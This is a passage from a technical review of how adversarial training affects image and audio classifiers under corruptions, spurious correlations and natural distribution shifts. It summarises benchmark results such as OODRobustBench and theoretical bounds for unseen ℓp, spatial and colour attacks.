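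The link is stronger for synthetic corruptions. Wenzel and colleagues found that adversarial error on ordinary images correlated highly with error on corrupted ones, and suggested measuring adversarial error if corruptions are the concern. Researchers disputed for some time whether adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images. Ford and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10, while others found that publicly available robust ImageNet models were no better than standard ones.

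Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that the negative results came from using such models as they were. Their developers had chosen the perturbation radius with attacks in mind, and nobody had checked whether a different radius would suit corruptions better. Kireev and colleagues trained networks at a range of radii and tested them on 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-100 consists of every tenth ImageNet class. These are the results at the best radii:

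| Dataset and training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ adversarial | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 adversarial | 86.3% | 48.4% |

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Training at the usual radius of 8/255 produced a network that was more robust to attacks than one with standard training but slightly less accurate on corrupted images, at 73.8%. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the loss of ordinary accuracy at larger radii, which eventually lowers accuracy on corrupted images too.

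They report ordinary and corrupted accuracy but don't calculate effective robustness. It clearly improved on CIFAR-10, where relative robustness was 8.1 points for ℓ∞ training and 8.8 for ℓ2, even though ordinary accuracy fell slightly. If accuracy on corrupted images normally rises with ordinary accuracy, the gain in effective robustness must be even larger than those figures. On ImageNet-100, the gain was less than one point, so results from small images may not carry over to larger ones.

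The CIFAR-10 gain also calls for caution because it is an average. Accuracy under fog and altered contrast fell with every method tested, much as Yi and colleagues found for heavy fog.

Second, random noise worked at least as well as adversarial training. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to all the training images, accuracy on corrupted images was 80.5%, lower than with adversarial training, but when they added it to only half, accuracy was 85.0%, which was higher. Noise of a given strength moves nearly every image by about the same distance, so a network trained only on noisy images handles that distance well but does worse on images that have moved less. Leaving half the images unaltered fixes this. Adversarial training doesn't have the problem because its attacks can move an image by any distance up to a limit. The comparison favors the noise method, since noise is also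 among the test corruptions, but the result suggests that much of the benefit doesn't require adversarial examples.

### Newer studies of images and sound

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers a much wider range of modern networks. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, using every combination of two kinds of adversarial training and three fine-tuning procedures. Each resulting model was tested on unaltered images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and common corruptions, for a total of 7,200 measurements. All the training used ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, so the other attacks and the corruptions were new to the models.

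With the most thorough fine-tuning procedure, the average correlation between scores on the five tests was 0.795, with 0.850 among large networks and 0.611 among small ones. At first sight, this is strong evidence that robustness is a general property and seems to contradict Wenzel and colleagues.

The figure isn't adjusted for ordinary accuracy, which is itself one of the five scores in the average. A good pretrained network can do well on all five tests just by being good at the task, and the top-ranked configuration did start from a large network pretrained on a large labelled dataset. The average also uses the absolute value of each correlation, so a strong negative relationship would raise it as much as a strong positive one. None of the five tests is a natural shift. The study is useful for choosing a network to fine-tune, which was its purpose, but it can't show that adversarial robustness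 predicts anything beyond ordinary accuracy.

The most encouraging recent result for a natural shift comes from *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025). Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues trained models to identify birds from recordings that people had made of individual animals. They tested the models on seven collections from microphones left running outdoors, which pick up overlapping species, wind and other noise, and chose the perturbation radius using an eighth collection. They scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives each species equal weight.

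Adversarial training raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard image-style network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a model that compares sounds with learned prototypes. The largest gains were 0.07. For example, the prototype model rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on a noisy collection with many overlapping calls. Scores barely changed on the easiest collection, where the score with standard training was already 0.68.

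These gains are relative robustness on a natural shift, which Taori and colleagues rarely found. They don't establish effective robustness, because all the scores are for outdoor recordings and the models might have improved by a similar amount on ordinary recordings. Heinrich and colleagues also tested whether gains were larger on larger shifts. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the version of adversarial training described above, and 0.75 for a version that attacks the network's internal representation instead of its output. With only seven collections, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

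The training method both altered the inputs and perturbed the network's parameters, and perturbing the parameters can by itself improve performance on new data. Standard training did neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the altered inputs.

More fundamentally, this is not evidence that robust models handle shifts better, because these models had little adversarial robustness. They were trained with perturbations of up to 0.1, but on a scale where 1 means that an attack has no effect, every model scored below 0.01 against attacks on its output at 0.05. Adversarial training still improved accuracy on the outdoor recordings, perhaps mainly by adding variety to the training data. If so, a model's measured adversarial robustness would be a poor guide to how much it had benefited.

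## Why adversarial training helps under some shifts and hurts under others

Adversarial training makes networks better at classifying noisy images and worse at classifying foggy ones. A likely reason is that it changes which features a model relies on. It then raises accuracy when a shift damages features the model has stopped using, and lowers accuracy when a shift damages features the model now uses more. Researchers have developed this idea for spurious features, for coarse and fine detail in images, and for training data from several environments.

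### A model with core and spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a case simple enough to solve. The model predicts a number Y instead of a class:

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{*}\rangle+W$$

X is a list of Gaussian features, θ* holds their true weights, and W is random noise. The angle brackets mean that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The true weights are zero on the spurious features, which correlate with the core features but have no effect of their own on Y. A model with weights θ predicts ⟨X, θ⟩, and an attacker may add any δ whose ℓp size is at most ε. The adversarial loss is the average worst-case squared error:

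$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

The maximum has a simple form:

1. Without an attack, the error is r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩. The attack changes it by −⟨δ, θ⟩.
2. By Hölder's inequality, the size of ⟨δ, θ⟩ is at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ reaches this limit. Since −δ is also allowed, the attacker can always push the error further from zero. The worst squared error is therefore (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
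3. The error r is Gaussian with mean zero. If its standard deviation is σ_θ, the average of |r| is √(2/π) σ_θ.

Expanding the square and averaging gives:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\,\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two penalise large weights. The penalty uses the dual norm, ‖θ‖_q, which differs from the attack's own norm except when p = 2. Suppose a core feature has weight 1, and a spurious feature equals it exactly in the training data. Splitting the weight equally between them leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the penalty:

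| Attack | Norm in the penalty | All weight on core: (1, 0) | Split: (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ (largest weight) | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 (root of the summed squares) | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 (sum of absolute weights) | 1 | 1 |

With ε = 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, splitting the weight between two features reduces the loss under ℓ2 attacks from 0.34 to 0.19 but leaves it at 0.34 under ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 attacker has one budget for all features and must divide it when the model uses two. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by the full ε at once, so a second feature offers no protection.

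This changes with the relative scale of the two features. If the spurious feature is always three times the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature. Using only the spurious feature then reduces the ℓ1 norm of the weights from 1 to ⅓, so ℓ∞ training favours the spurious feature too. If the spurious feature is smaller than the core feature, ℓ∞ training gives it no weight, while ℓ2 training still gives it some.

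The split increases error when the two features are no longer correlated. If both features have variance 1 and become independent in new data, the split model's average squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.51. The error of a model that uses only the core feature stays at 0.01.

Moayeri and colleagues also solved for the best weights numerically, with two core features, three spurious ones and an imperfect correlation. In this setting, ordinary training would use only the core features. Training against larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks moved more weight to the spurious features, while training against ℓ∞ attacks did so only when those features had a larger scale. Their theorem proves the formula for the loss, but the claim that reliance on spurious features grows with the size of the attack rests on these numerical solutions. The analysis also assumes unlimited data and separate inputs for core and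 spurious features. The second assumption is reasonable when the spurious feature is an animal's background, but not when it is the animal's colour.

### Backgrounds in twenty robust models

To test these predictions, Moayeri and colleagues took twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues had published. They covered two sizes of ResNet, with five ℓ2 radii and five ℓ∞ radii for each. The comparison was with standard networks of the same design, on five datasets:

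| Dataset | Test | Result for adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Replace each background with one from the same class or from a random class | Random backgrounds cost more accuracy than for standard networks in 9 of 10 ℓ2 and 5 of 10 ℓ∞ networks |
| Waterbirds | Put land birds over water and water birds over land | Larger loss of accuracy in 10 of 10 ℓ2 and 6 of 10 ℓ∞ networks |
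| RIVAL10 | Add noise to the object or to the background | Relative sensitivity to the object fell after both kinds of training |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Add noise to core or other regions | Relative sensitivity to core regions fell after ℓ2 training but not ℓ∞ training |
| ObjectNet | Photograph household objects from new angles and in new surroundings | Accuracy fell by a larger proportion than on ImageNet |

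Adversarial training can make a network rely much more on image backgrounds. With random backgrounds, a standard ResNet50 lost 9.7% of the accuracy it had with same-class backgrounds, while the version trained at the largest ℓ2 radius lost 18.9%. That version's ordinary accuracy was also much lower, at 56.1% compared with 75.8% for the standard network. The loss from random backgrounds generally grew with the training radius. Five networks of other designs, each adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, also relied more on backgrounds than their standard versions.

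The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence than the tests that swap only the background. Moayeri and colleagues adjusted for ordinary accuracy by dividing ObjectNet accuracy by ImageNet accuracy. This ratio fell with adversarial training, while the same ratio for images with simulated corruptions stayed roughly constant. But the ratio can fall even when effective robustness doesn't. Suppose a standard model gets 76% on ImageNet and 36% on ObjectNet, and the log-odds of a correct answer change by the same amount on both datasets from one standard model to another. A standard model with 56% on ImageNet would then get about 18% on ObjectNet, so the ratio would drop from 0.47 to 0.33 even though neither model was trained for robustness. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, so even a real loss there might not be due to backgrounds.

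Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse effect, whether a spurious feature can make a network more robust to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually redder and the other five usually greener, then trained networks on them without adversarial training. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack on test images with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as ordinary accuracy. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ radius, so a small perturbation could not easily undo it. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' argument that adversarial training can favour spurious features that are hard to perturb.

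### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features

In some wider networks, the background gap was smaller after ℓ∞ training than after standard training. Under Moayeri and colleagues' theory, ℓ∞ training can ignore a spurious feature, but they acknowledge that the theory can't explain why it would do better than standard training. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) identifies conditions under which it should.

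They consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A core feature always follows the label, and a spurious feature agrees with the label with probability ζ in the training data. Each feature forms two Gaussian clusters, centred at μ and −μ with covariance Σ. Its separability, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, measures how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread. For a feature that is a single number with variance 1, m is μ². The best guess of which cluster a value came from is then right 69% of the time when μ = 0.5, and about 98% of the time when μ = 2.

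Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because each perturbation depends on the current model, which depends on all the earlier perturbations. Wang and colleagues replace this loop with a two-stage proxy:

1. Train a linear classifier on unaltered data.
2. Move each training example by ε in the direction that most reduces this classifier's support for the correct label.
3. Train a second classifier on the moved examples.

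They then compare the two classifiers on unaltered test data with ζ = 0.5, where the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

The extreme case where ζ is 1 shows why separability matters. If both features also have variance 1, the best weights are proportional to the cluster centres. Suppose the core feature's centre is 2 and the spurious feature's is 1, so standard training gives weights in the ratio 2:1. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from both centres, leaving 1.5 and 0.5, so adversarial training gives weights in the ratio 3:1 and the classifier relies more on the core feature. If the centres are swapped, the same attack changes the ratio from 1:2 to 1:3, and the classifier relies more on the spurious feature. An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it leaves the ratio unchanged in this case.

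Wang and colleagues found that when the spurious correlation was weaker, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data across a wide range of separabilities. The first classifier already gives a moderately correlated spurious feature little weight, and taking the same amount from both features hurts the smaller one more. When the correlation was very strong, the perturbations helped if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, but could hurt if it was harder to separate. ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy.

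Experiments with a linear classifier on two-dimensional Gaussian data matched the theory, and standard adversarial training produced a pattern similar to the proxy's, which is good evidence for the proxy in this setting. But the data came from the same equations as the theory, so the experiments can't show whether photographs behave the same way. Wang and colleagues say that separability is hard to measure in real data. The roughly even split among Moayeri and colleagues' ℓ∞ networks is what we would expect if separability varied, but nobody has measured whether the animals or the backgrounds in those datasets are easier to separate.

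ℓ∞ training may create another weakness even when it reduces reliance on spurious features. An ℓ1 penalty tends to concentrate weight on a few inputs, and *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) describes a similar effect in image networks. After ℓ∞ training, a network's answer depends heavily on a small number of pixels, and the network does worse than a standard one if noise or an obstruction covers them.

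### Coarse and fine detail

Fog and noise don't change which background goes with which animal, so adversarial training's different effects on them need another explanation. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly and carry broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, propose that adversarial training makes networks rely more on low frequencies. Random noise has much more of its energy in high frequencies than natural images do, and blur mostly removes high frequencies, so a network that ignores fine detail should cope better with both. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies the network relies on, so it should cope worse with them.

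Yin and colleagues tested this by adding single wave patterns of equal size to CIFAR-10 images. The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. They also trained a network behind a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from every image:

| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
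|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

The filter is the best evidence for the frequency account because it improves accuracy on noise and blur and lowers it on fog and contrast without using any adversarial examples.

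In this table, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 5 points on low-contrast images and by 9 points on unaltered ones, so the drop on low-contrast images could simply reflect a less accurate network. Kireev and colleagues' results rule this out as a general explanation. At an ℓ2 training radius of 0.1, their network lost only 1.5 points on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 77.5% in fog and from 76.4% to 63.5% at altered contrast. In Gaussian noise, its accuracy rose from 47.1% to 83.4%. Increasing the radius to 0.5 barely changed accuracy in noise (83.8%) but reduced it to 61.5% in fog and 50.5% at altered contrast. Even the smallest radius they tried, 0.01, lowered accuracy by a few points in both of these conditions.

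The pattern also appears on larger images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ℓ∞ adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, especially those with fog or altered contrast. In *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024), Zhang, Weng and colleagues restored the frequencies of filtered images step by step, starting with the lowest. Adversarially trained networks soon stopped improving and gained little accuracy from the high frequencies, while standard networks kept improving on unattacked images.

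Sensitivity to low frequencies doesn't fully explain why networks do badly on fog. If it did, training on low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because natural images have most of their content there. The noise also didn't reproduce how the waves in fog line up, which is what makes fog look like fog.

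The trade-off isn't inevitable. AutoAugment, which trains models on images altered by a varied mixture of transformations, raised accuracy on nearly all the corruptions Yin and colleagues tested. Accuracy reached 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on reduced contrast, even after the researchers removed the transformations that directly change brightness and contrast.

### Perturbations shared within an environment

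Xin and colleagues arrived at the shared perturbations they used against changed backgrounds through a comparison with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for training on data from several environments, such as photographs taken on grass and on snow. IRM is designed to find features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. A feature whose relation to the label changes between environments should fail this test.

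In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, and for small perturbations adversarial training does too. Write g(x) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, and average over the images in an environment:

$$\text{one perturbation per image: }\ \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)\| \qquad \text{one per environment: }\ \varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,g(x)\big\|$$

Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises the loss on one image and lowers it by the same amount on another. These sensitivities cancel in the per-environment penalty but not in the per-image penalty. If brightening the pixel raises the loss on both images, the sensitivities count toward both penalties. A shared perturbation therefore targets sensitivities common to an environment, such as a response to grass. Xin and colleagues proved that the usual IRM penalty is the square of a reweighted version of the per-environment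 penalty. This similarity motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it removes spurious features.

They tested it on two datasets with mainly correlation shift (Colored MNIST and NICO, which shows objects in different contexts) and two with mainly diversity shift (PACS, with different artistic styles, and Terra Incognita, with wildlife cameras in new places):

| Training | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
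|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per environment | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |

The gain on Colored MNIST is large, but on NICO the differences are within the reported uncertainty of one or two points, and on Terra Incognita they are negligible. With a single perturbation for all the training data, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 58.7%, about the same as with standard training, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which environment each image came from. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't use that information.

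### Which shifts should improve

| Account | Should improve | Should get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Core and spurious features | Small changes to the input, with correlations intact | Broken correlations, after ℓ1 or ℓ2 training, or after ℓ∞ training if the spurious feature has a larger scale |
| Separability | Broken correlations after ℓ∞ training, if they were moderate or the core feature is easier to separate | Broken correlations, if they were very strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate |
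| Frequency | Noise, blur and other damage to fine detail | Fog and altered contrast |
| Shared perturbations | Changed correlations, if the training data include labelled environments in which they vary | No specific prediction |

The frequency account may support the prediction about ℓ2 training for new backgrounds. Xin and colleagues point out that a background such as grass consists mostly of low frequencies, while an animal's shape and texture contain much higher ones. A network that no longer uses fine detail may therefore lose more information about the animal than about the grass.

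Less reliance on texture could explain why some adversarially trained networks improved on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects. But Kireev and colleagues' networks, trained at the small radii that worked best for corruptions, showed little improvement on renditions. On the ImageNet-R images that belonged to their 100 classes, accuracy was 33.2% with both standard and adversarial training. On photographs repainted in artistic styles, it rose from 16.6% to 18.1% with ℓ∞ training and 17.7% with ℓ2 training. A larger radius might further reduce reliance on texture, but it would also lower accuracy more in fog and on ordinary photographs.

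## Whether adversarial robustness survives new data and new attacks

A deployed model may face an attack and a distribution shift at the same time, as when someone alters a photograph that is already foggy. It may also face a kind of attack that its developer didn't train it to resist. A model that is robust in both situations isn't necessarily more accurate on shifted data that nobody has attacked. Suppose one model is 60% accurate on foggy photographs and 45% accurate after an attacker alters them, while another is 80% accurate before the attack and 0% after. The first is far more robust to attacks on foggy photographs, but the second is the better choice if nobody attacks.

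### Testing 706 models

Li and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness in OODRobustBench. They collected 187 public models and trained another 519, nearly all of them adversarially with one of three perturbation sets. The dataset shifts were 15 simulated corruptions and eight natural shifts, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. On shifted images, the attacker used the same perturbation set as in training. A model's score gives equal weight to its average on the natural shifts and its average on the corruptions.

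They also ran six unseen attacks on the ordinary test images. Two use ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls that differ in norm or radius from the one used in training. Two more, PPGD and LPA, limit a learned perceptual distance instead of pixel distance. StAdv shifts parts of the image slightly, and ReColor changes its colours.

| Training | Models | Average loss of robustness on shifted data | Average loss under unseen attacks |
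|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 396 | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 239 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 56 | 27 | 22 |

Fog and altered contrast were again among the hardest conditions. They lowered the robustness of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models by 30 and 32 points, while the three kinds of noise lowered it by 8 to 12.

Li and colleagues also found that the most robust models lost the most robustness, and concluded that improving robustness on ordinary data brings diminishing returns. The best CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model fell from 70.8% to an average of 40.1% across shifted data and unseen attacks, and a much weaker one fell from 43.3% to 25.1%. But these models kept 57% and 58% of their robustness, so the better one lost more points mainly because it started higher.

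### Robustness on the line

Robustness on ordinary data strongly predicted robustness on shifted data. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation (R² above 0.9) in 17 of the 19 shifts. The exceptions were impulse noise (0.81) and Gaussian noise (0.86). R² was also above 0.9 for most shifts in the other two groups of models.

The OODRobustBench website argues that the linear trend for robustness doesn't simply follow from the similar trend for accuracy, because accuracy and robustness tend to trade off against each other. An earlier analysis for RobustBench also found linear trends, but it covered only three shifts and 39 models of two related designs.

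Few techniques moved models far from the line. Li and colleagues compared models that differed in training data, image augmentation, architecture, size and training method, and every model's robustness on shifted data was within two points of the line's prediction. A developer who wants robustness on new photographs can therefore do well by choosing the model that is most robust on the old ones.

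The same measurement says little about shifted accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between robustness on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data, and on ImageNet only a weak one. Four CIFAR-10 models illustrate why:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Ordinary robustness | Shifted robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed network for corrupted images | 96.6% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
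| Kireev and colleagues' network for corrupted images | 94.8% | 80.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Most robust ℓ∞ model | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 44.5% |
| Weaker ℓ∞ model | 83.3% | 65.0% | 43.3% | 25.4% |

The two networks with almost no adversarial robustness have the highest accuracy on shifted data, so high shifted accuracy doesn't require it. Between the two adversarially trained models, the more robust one is also more accurate on shifted data, as we would expect if it is a better model overall. The correlation therefore depends on which models are in the collection. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation on CIFAR-10 partly to models they trained themselves, many of which were accurate but not robust.

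Adversarial training made accuracy on shifted data easier to predict from accuracy on unshifted data. Under Gaussian noise, R² was about 0 for standard models and 0.84 for adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues think this is because corruptions reduce the accuracy of standard models by very different amounts, and adversarial training makes the reductions more similar.

### How far the line can be extended

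Li and colleagues also used the lines to estimate how robust a future model could be on shifted data if it were perfectly robust on ordinary data. If the line has slope a and intercept b, in percentage points, then:

$$\text{ceiling}=100a+b$$

For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the line for natural shifts has a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of −6.3, which gives a ceiling of 57.7%. The line for corruptions gives a ceiling of 74.8%, so the average is 66%. The average ceiling is 71% for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 43% for the ImageNet models. Under unseen attacks, the ceiling is 52% for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, 35% for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 52% for the ImageNet models. Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods may never be enough and that the field needs new ones.

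That conclusion assumes the line stays straight well beyond the data. The most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model in the benchmark reached 70.8%, so the last 29 points are extrapolation.

The choice of scale matters a great deal here. Li and colleagues fitted lines to raw percentages, whereas Taori and colleagues used log-odds for accuracy. On a log-odds scale, any rising line reaches 100% on shifted data when robustness on ordinary data reaches 100%, so there is no lower ceiling. We can compare the two scales by drawing a line on each through the two adversarially trained models in the table above:

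| Robustness on ordinary data | Shifted robustness, raw percentages | Shifted robustness, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 35% | 34% |
| 80% | 51% | 54% |
| 90% | 58% | 68% |
| 99% | 64% | 93% |
| 100% | 65% | 100% |

Between the two models, the predictions differ by only about one point, so even a very good fit in that range is weak evidence for either scale. A real model with 57.2% robustness on ordinary data had 35.9% on shifted data, slightly above both predictions. The predictions are still similar at 80% but very different at 99%. The lines are therefore useful for forecasting the next few improvements, but the ceilings mostly result from using raw percentages.

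Perfect robustness may also be the wrong endpoint. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, would level off near 90% because some attacked images no longer show their original class. At 90% robust accuracy, the predictions on the two scales are 58% and 68%.

The linear fit also depends on the mix of models. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker models, R² fell considerably for several shifts, including noise, fog and contrast. The models that departed from the line were mostly strong public ones, whose training methods were more varied than those of the models the researchers trained themselves. The best future models will probably resemble the public ones, for which the line is less reliable.

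### Attacks the model did not train against

How well robustness carries over to a new attack depends on how similar the attack is to the one used in training. The table gives R² between robustness to the training attack and robustness to each unseen attack, all on ordinary images:

| Unseen attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ models | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 models | ImageNet, ℓ∞ models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, new radius or norm | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
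| ℓ2, new radius or norm | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Colour (ReColor) | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Spatial (StAdv) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Perceptual (PPGD) | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Perceptual (LPA) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Average robustness to all six | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

A model's robustness at one ℓp radius predicts its robustness at another radius well, and its robustness under another norm fairly well. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, it hardly predicts robustness to spatial attacks or to LPA. The high R² for the average is misleading, because the training attack barely predicts three of the attacks included in it. Some of the figures may be low because nearly every model fails, which leaves little variation to predict. Even a model trained on perceptual attacks kept only 9.8% accuracy under LPA.

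Testing on unseen attacks can greatly change a model's ranking. A 2020 model by Pang and colleagues ranked 70th among CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models on ordinary data but third once the benchmark included shifted data and unseen attacks. It uses hypersphere embedding, which scales the network's final features and weights to a fixed length so that only their directions affect the answer. Its robustness to unseen attacks was 46.2%, compared with 27.9% for a similarly robust model trained with ordinary PGD. The two scored almost the same on shifted data, at 32.5% and 32.1%, so the rise came from the unseen attacks. Attacks designed for this model might lower its scores.

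Another model fell from 22nd to 57th. It lost 46 points of robustness under Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9. Three other models made with the same method didn't have this problem, so the method alone can't explain it.

### A bound for unseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to a known attack guarantees robustness to a stronger one. Let S(x) be the perturbation set used in training and T(x) a larger set that contains it. Split the model into a part h that turns an image into a list of features and a part g that turns the features into an answer. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is the furthest apart that two perturbed versions of the same image can be in feature space, averaged over the data:

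$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)}\big\|h(u)-h(v)\big\|_2\Big]$$

The bound follows in three steps:

1. Take the most damaging input in S(x) and the most damaging one in T(x). Both are in T(x), because T(x) contains S(x).
2. The features of these two inputs can therefore be no further apart than the largest distance over T(x).
3. If g changes its output by at most σ per unit of feature distance, and the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of output, then the two losses differ by at most ρσ times that distance.

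Averaging over the data, with L_S and L_T for the worst-case losses over the two sets, gives:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The developer doesn't know T and so can't measure V(h,T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an expansion function exists, which limits the variation over T given the variation over S. If h is linear, for example, raising the radius from 8/255 to 12/255 increases the variation by exactly half. They prove that such a function exists between ℓp balls for linear features, as long as h doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others. When S contains only the unaltered image, the variation over S is always zero and gives no information about the variation over T. They have no proof for neural networks, but across 315 saved versions of 15 networks, a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to bound the variation over larger ℓp sets.

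This suggests a training method, variation regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the variation over S to the usual adversarial loss. Dai and colleagues tested it on a large CIFAR-10 network trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In the rows for unseen attacks, a model has to withstand the training attack as well:

| Test | Adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.9% | 72.7% |
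| Training attack | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| ℓ∞, radius 12/255 | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| ℓ2, radius 1 | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Spatial | 2.3% | 25.3% |
| All of these and a colour attack | 1.1% | 14.7% |

The gain against spatial attacks is impressive, since the network never trained on them, but it came with a 13-point drop in ordinary accuracy. The bound limits only the gap between two losses, and a model can close that gap by having equally high losses on both. In the extreme case, a model that gives every image the same output has no variation. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may not predict the loss under unseen attacks well.

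In OODRobustBench, a model trained this way had 34.7% robustness to unseen attacks, compared with 26.5% for a PGD-trained model of similar design. The two had almost the same robustness on shifted data (31.8% and 31.6%), but the first model's accuracy on that data was much lower (56.1% compared with 68.1%). So a training method can improve robustness to unseen attacks while reducing accuracy on shifted data.

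A later bound does not require one set to contain the other. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider defenders who learn of new attacks one at a time and retrain the model briefly after each. They bound the gap between two attacks by the sum of how far each can move the model's outputs from those for the unaltered image. Penalising this distance raised accuracy under the worst of three successive attacks (ℓ2, spatial and colour) by about 5.5 points. The method still needs examples of each new attack, because they found that adversarial training alone generalises poorly to unseen ones. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) likewise describes the gains across the wider field from new training objectives, larger models and ensembles as limited.

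### Malware and language models

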